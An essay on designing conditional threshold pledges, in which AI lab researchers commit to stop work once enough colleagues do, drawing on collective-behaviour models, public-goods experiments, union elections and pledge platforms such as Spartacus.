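Real people may get past these gaps more easily. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated crowds whose members sometimes acted a little before or after their threshold was reached. This randomness made the crowd's outcome more predictable, because a gap in the thresholds no longer reliably stopped the riot. At a lab, though, acting early means walking out with fewer people than you wanted. Macy and Evtushenko also described a crowd in which everyone would follow one rioter but nobody will go first, and many AI researchers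 may be in that position.

### The largest group that supports itself

Each signer privately tells the organisers how many others would have to stop work for them to stop too. The organisers then find the largest *k* such that at least *k* signers named *k* − 1 or fewer. Those signers stop work together, so no one has to go first, and everyone else carries on.

In the altered crowd, *k* is still 100, because all 100 people named 99 or fewer. A riot grows from the lowest number up and stops at the first gap, but counting for the pledge starts from the highest number, so the gap doesn't matter.

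One outright refusal can still greatly reduce *k*. Suppose the person who named 50 in the altered crowd won't join on any terms. Every group larger than 50 is then one person short, so *k* falls from 100 to 50.

The table applies the rule to the invented lab with 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 have signed.

| Signers | Others each of them requires | Signers who require that many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
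| 40 | 49 | 40 |
| 60 | 99 | 100 |
| 120 | 199 | 220 |
| 80 | 249 | 300 |
| 100 | 499 | 400 |

Here *k* is 300, since 300 people named 249 or fewer. The other 100 signers need a group of 500, but only 400 people have signed. The pledge would have failed with a fixed threshold of 500, and with a threshold of 100 only the first 100 people would have signed, because the others wouldn't risk stopping with so few. A threshold of 250 would have produced the same group of 300, but organisers would have had to guess that number.

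### Conditions that name two labs

A signer can also make her promise depend on people at a rival lab. In the next table, each number includes the signer herself.

| Signers | Must stop at Lab A | Must stop at Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at Lab A | 100 | none |
| 100 at Lab A | 150 | 50 |
| 60 at Lab A | 200 | 150 |
| 40 at Lab B | 100 | 40 |
| 80 at Lab B | 150 | 100 |
| 20 at Lab B | 200 | 120 |

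To find the largest group, organisers start with everyone, remove anyone whose condition fails, and repeat until no more conditions fail. At first there are 210 people at Lab A and 140 at Lab B. The 60 people at Lab A who want 150 at Lab B drop out, which leaves 150 at Lab A. The 20 people at Lab B who want 200 at Lab A then drop out. Everyone else's condition holds, so 150 people stop at Lab A and 120 at Lab B.

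If ten more people at Lab B had signed on the same terms as the 40, nobody would have dropped out, and 360 people would have stopped instead of 270. If the staff had waited to see others stop first, nobody would have stopped, because every signer's pledge requires at least 100 people to stop at Lab A.

This method always gives a single answer, because if two groups each satisfy all their own members, combining them only adds people, so the combined group satisfies everyone too. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) applies the same principle to countries. Each country states how much it will do for each level of action by the others, and the mechanism selects the largest set of actions consistent with all the statements. A country can promise any kind of action, such as cutting emissions or donating vaccines, as long as more effort by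 others never reduces what it promises.

That last requirement could fail at a lab. A researcher might be willing to stop with 200 colleagues but not with 900, because she wants somebody careful left to look after the models. Organisers would have to reject such conditions.

Organisers don't need to set a per-lab minimum for signers who name a number for each lab. Someone at Anthropic who distrusts OpenAI can require more signers there, while a colleague who only cares about safety in numbers can ignore OpenAI.

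### Five students and twenty rounds

Andreas Reischmann (2015) tested the single-number version of the rule in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, with 195 people, mostly students, in groups of five that stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep ten points or invest them, and each investment gave everyone in the group six points. A player who invested alone lost four points, but if all five invested, each got 30 points instead of ten.

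In some groups, each player chose whether to invest. In the others, each player either refused to invest or said how many of the other four had to invest before she would, and a computer found the largest set of players whose conditions were all met.

When every player benefited from the investments and knew the others did too, players using the conditional rule invested 93% of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with 60% in the ordinary game. In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the investments, and only she knew whether she would gain. This is more like a lab, where some colleagues want to win the race and don't say so. Among players who did benefit, the rates were 81% with the conditional rule and 53% in the ordinary game.

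The theory explains how the number of investors can grow. Suppose three of five players will each invest if at least two others do, and the remaining two refuse. Either refuser can safely switch to "only if all four others invest", because she would then invest only in a full group, where she would earn more than she does now. Once both have switched, all five invest. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that if players revise their answers in this cautious way, a group can settle only on an outcome where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. In the game where everyone benefits, that means four or five investors.

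In the experiment, 14 of the 20 groups with the conditional rule had settled by the end, all at such a point. But only about half the answers were of the cautious kind, so the theory predicts where groups end up better than how they get there.

The results are less encouraging for a pledge that triggers once. In the early rounds, groups with the conditional rule invested about as often as the others. They began investing more often than the others as players learned from real gains and losses, which researchers can't do before their first walkout. Signers could revise their numbers as a published tally grew, but nobody would lose anything by choosing the wrong number until the pledge triggered.

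Cooperation also collapsed near the end when players didn't know who benefited. Some tried to free-ride in groups that needed every member, and the rest then stopped investing.

The game also differs from a lab in that every extra investment was worth the same, while at a lab the first 150 people to stop may achieve almost nothing. Reischmann thought a fixed threshold suited projects that need a certain total. But Reischmann (2015) pointed out in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision* that a designer who doesn't know what people want may set the threshold where nobody contributes. Under the conditional rule, the number comes from the players' own answers.

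### Inflated numbers

Signers have good reasons to overstate their numbers. Someone who wants 199 colleagues to stop, and expects a quarter of signers to break their promise, would need to ask for 266. Others will add a margin out of fear, or name a high number in the hope that the rest will stop without them.

In the single-lab table, the same 300 people would still act if every signer added 50 to her number, but nobody would if every signer added 51. The 80 people who had asked for 249 others would then want 300, and there are only 299 others for each of them to count. Without those 80, the 120 people below them would have too few others to meet their own numbers, and the same would happen to each lower group, down to the first 40.

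Organisers could reduce the need for a margin by asking signers to confirm shortly before the calculation and leaving out anyone who didn't reply. They could also explain that a signer who names a low number will never have to act with fewer people than that, as long as the others keep their word.

The opposite problem appears if nobody pads their number. In theory, a group of 300 is most stable when everyone requires exactly 299 others. Nobody can free-ride, because one person staying at work would release everyone, but so would one resignation. In the table, up to 50 of the 300 could drop out without breaking anyone's condition. That protects the walkout, but it also means any one of the 300 could stay at work and the walkout would still go ahead.

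### Explaining and checking the result

Organisers can explain a fixed threshold in one sentence, and an auditor only has to count verified names. With individual numbers, the auditor also has to check what each person asked for and repeat the calculation. A few false entries can have large effects. In the two-lab example, if the ten extra people at Lab B had been fake, the 60 people at Lab A who wanted 150 signers at Lab B would have walked out under terms they had never accepted.

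Publishing every number without names would let signers check the result themselves, but it would also help managers break up the walkout. At the invented lab, managers would see that the walkout depends on the 120 people asking for 199 colleagues. If managers persuaded 51 of those 120 to withdraw, the 80 people who want 249 others would drop out, followed by the rest of the 120, and the walkout would shrink from 300 people to 100.

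The numbers are also dangerous if they leak with names attached. The 40 people willing to stop work if only 49 others do are the most determined staff at the lab, and a manager who wanted to break the pledge would know whom to pressure first. As with the list of key researchers, an outside lawyer could hold the numbers and publish only the size of the largest group.

### Adding a minimum

The rule finds a group willing to act, but that group may be too small to slow the work. If only the first 100 people in the table had signed, all of them would walk out, but this lab's schedule wouldn't slip until about 200 people were absent.

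Organisers can prevent this by stating a minimum of 200, below which nobody acts. This has the same effect as raising every number under 199 to 199. They still have to estimate the effective minimum, but they no longer have to guess how much support they could get above it.

The minimum also affects when people act. Without one, a pledge that triggers as soon as any group is large enough to meet its own members' numbers would have the first 100 people act while the other 200 were still deciding. Even with a minimum, it could trigger at 200 and miss 100 more. It would be better to do the calculation on a date announced in advance.

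### Tiers, deadlines and second attempts

Organisers could get some of the same benefits from simpler designs, such as tiers in which more signers trigger a larger action. At 100 signers, a lawyer might tell the press how many people had signed. At 200, the signers would refuse to work on AI systems that build their own successors, and at 300 they would stop all capabilities work. The climate mechanism allows promises with steps like these.

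Tiers let a pledge achieve something without reaching the top, and signers who keep a small promise give one another a reason to trust the next one. But the refusal at 200 would reveal the signers to managers before the full stop. Some people might also decide the middle tier was enough and stop recruiting.

Setting a deadline is even simpler. *Coordinating commitments through an online service*, a forum proposal for campaigns such as eating less meat, combines a minimum number of people with an expiry date. If too few have joined by then, nobody is bound by the pledge. For lab staff, a deadline would limit the time that a list of names exists and release people who had put off resigning in the hope of a joint walkout. The drawback is that a frightening incident might happen a week after the pledge expired.

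If a pledge misses its target, organisers can relaunch it with a lower target. Suppose a pledge for 500 people closes with 400. Organisers could ask the 400 privately whether they would act with 300, and anyone who said no would be released from the pledge. But if signers expect a second round, fewer will sign the first, since they can wait to see what the others accept. Asking each signer at the start for the smallest number they would act with collects this information in one round.

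### Asking people first

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* proposes a survey before any pledge. The survey could ask for each person's number, but the proposer thought it would probably need approval from an ethics board, because it would collect sensitive plans from people whose employers might identify them. Getting that approval would mean finding a university or research institute as a partner.

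The average of signers' numbers would be of little use. Granovetter modelled crowds whose members wanted to see 25 others rioting, on average, before they joined in, with most people close to that figure. When people's numbers differed only a little, about six rioted at most. When the spread passed a certain point, nearly 100 did. Organisers who expect staff to follow one another out would therefore need the full range of answers. Organisers using the largest-group rule would get nearly everyone in both crowds, because hardly anyone in them wants to see more than 60 others.

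People's answers may not predict what they do. Granovetter warned that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and that the same person has different ones in different situations. He reported a test by David Dozier, who used records from 18 Korean villages to estimate how many other women each woman waited for before she took up family planning, then predicted events in five more villages. Dozier's predictions beat the usual methods only when his estimates explained more than half the variation between women, and some of his information may have come from after the events.

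Union elections are a closer comparison to a pledge at a lab. In 1962 Frank McCulloch, who chaired the NLRB, compared the union cards employees had signed with the later votes. Unions with cards from 50% to 70% of employees won only 48% of their elections, and those with more than 70% won 74%. Employers had campaigned between the signing and the vote, as a lab surely would. In a 2002 review of research on intentions, much of it about health, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found that people carried out their good intentions only about half the time.

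A survey with that error could mislead organisers badly. If only half of each group in the single-lab table signed, nobody would walk out, rather than 150 people, because no group would be large enough to meet its own members' thresholds.

### Platforms that have tried thresholds

Several websites have run threshold campaigns, mostly for actions that put nobody's job at risk. CollAction's first campaigns sought 50 people to switch to ethical banks and 100 to give up meat for a month. Its founder, Ron, wrote in *CollAction history and lessons learned* that about 30,000 people had committed to actions through the site, but that it had not solved the problem of getting them to follow through. He thought deposits would help but would reduce sign-ups. For actions such as changing banks, he suggested that people authorise the site to act for them once the campaign reached its target. Signers of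 a lab pledge could similarly leave a signed notice with a lawyer, who would send it to their employer when the pledge was triggered.

CollAction's surveys also found that many people joined for reasons other than the condition. Some had long intended to do the thing they pledged, and others thought it would be more fun in a group. A large number of sign-ups on such a site is therefore weak evidence that conditions persuade people to join.

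Project Free Our Knowledge is closer to the AI case because its pool is a profession. Researchers promise to change how they work once enough people in their field agree, and until then the pledges are inactive and can be anonymous. The project chose simple actions and small thresholds, such as 100 pledges. One campaign asked scientists to preregister a study, which means publishing the plan before collecting data. By about September 2021 it had stalled at around 70 pledges in psychology, with fewer in other fields. An organiser wondered whether the threshold was necessary and considered asking the signers if they would go ahead without it. Psychologists who preregister give up only some time and flexibility, so the shortfall is a bad sign for a pledge that could end a career.

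A later campaign from the same project asked neuroscientists to share their code. *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023) says the pledge takes effect at a "user-defined threshold of support", but the abstract doesn't explain whether the user is the campaign's author or each signer.

Threshold commitments have worked better for planning events. *Catalyst*, a platform from Stanford, let people commit to an event only if enough others did. It also allowed different thresholds for different roles, such as the bakers and sellers at a bake sale. Over several months, users organised food bank volunteering, study groups and a game of human chess. The role thresholds resemble a separate minimum for key researchers, though a pledge among lab employees may face opposition that a bake sale does not.

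Spartacus.app is the platform most likely to host a pledge among lab staff. According to its *An online platform to solve collective action and coordination problems*, it keeps signers anonymous until their group reaches its threshold, and its two founders received $17,000 each to build it. One founder, Jordan Braunstein, wrote in a 2026 update that he had spent much of 2025 approaching unions and nonprofits, but few wanted to be the first to use an unproven tool. His small trials "rarely met a success threshold or measurable impact", though he gave no figures for their thresholds or pools. He found that the most valuable uses had short windows of opportunity that outsiders couldn't predict.

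Spartacus has since turned to AI safety, and nine organisations, including a union local at Columbia University, have signed non-binding letters saying they will try it if it gets funding. These letters are themselves conditional promises, and signing one takes little commitment. When Braunstein wrote, the project had money for another eight to ten weeks. Its first engineer had left in early 2025, and her replacement vanished mid-task in January 2026, which stopped most of the project for about three months. Before they hand over the names of hundreds of signers, organisers should find out who would keep the site running if that happened again.
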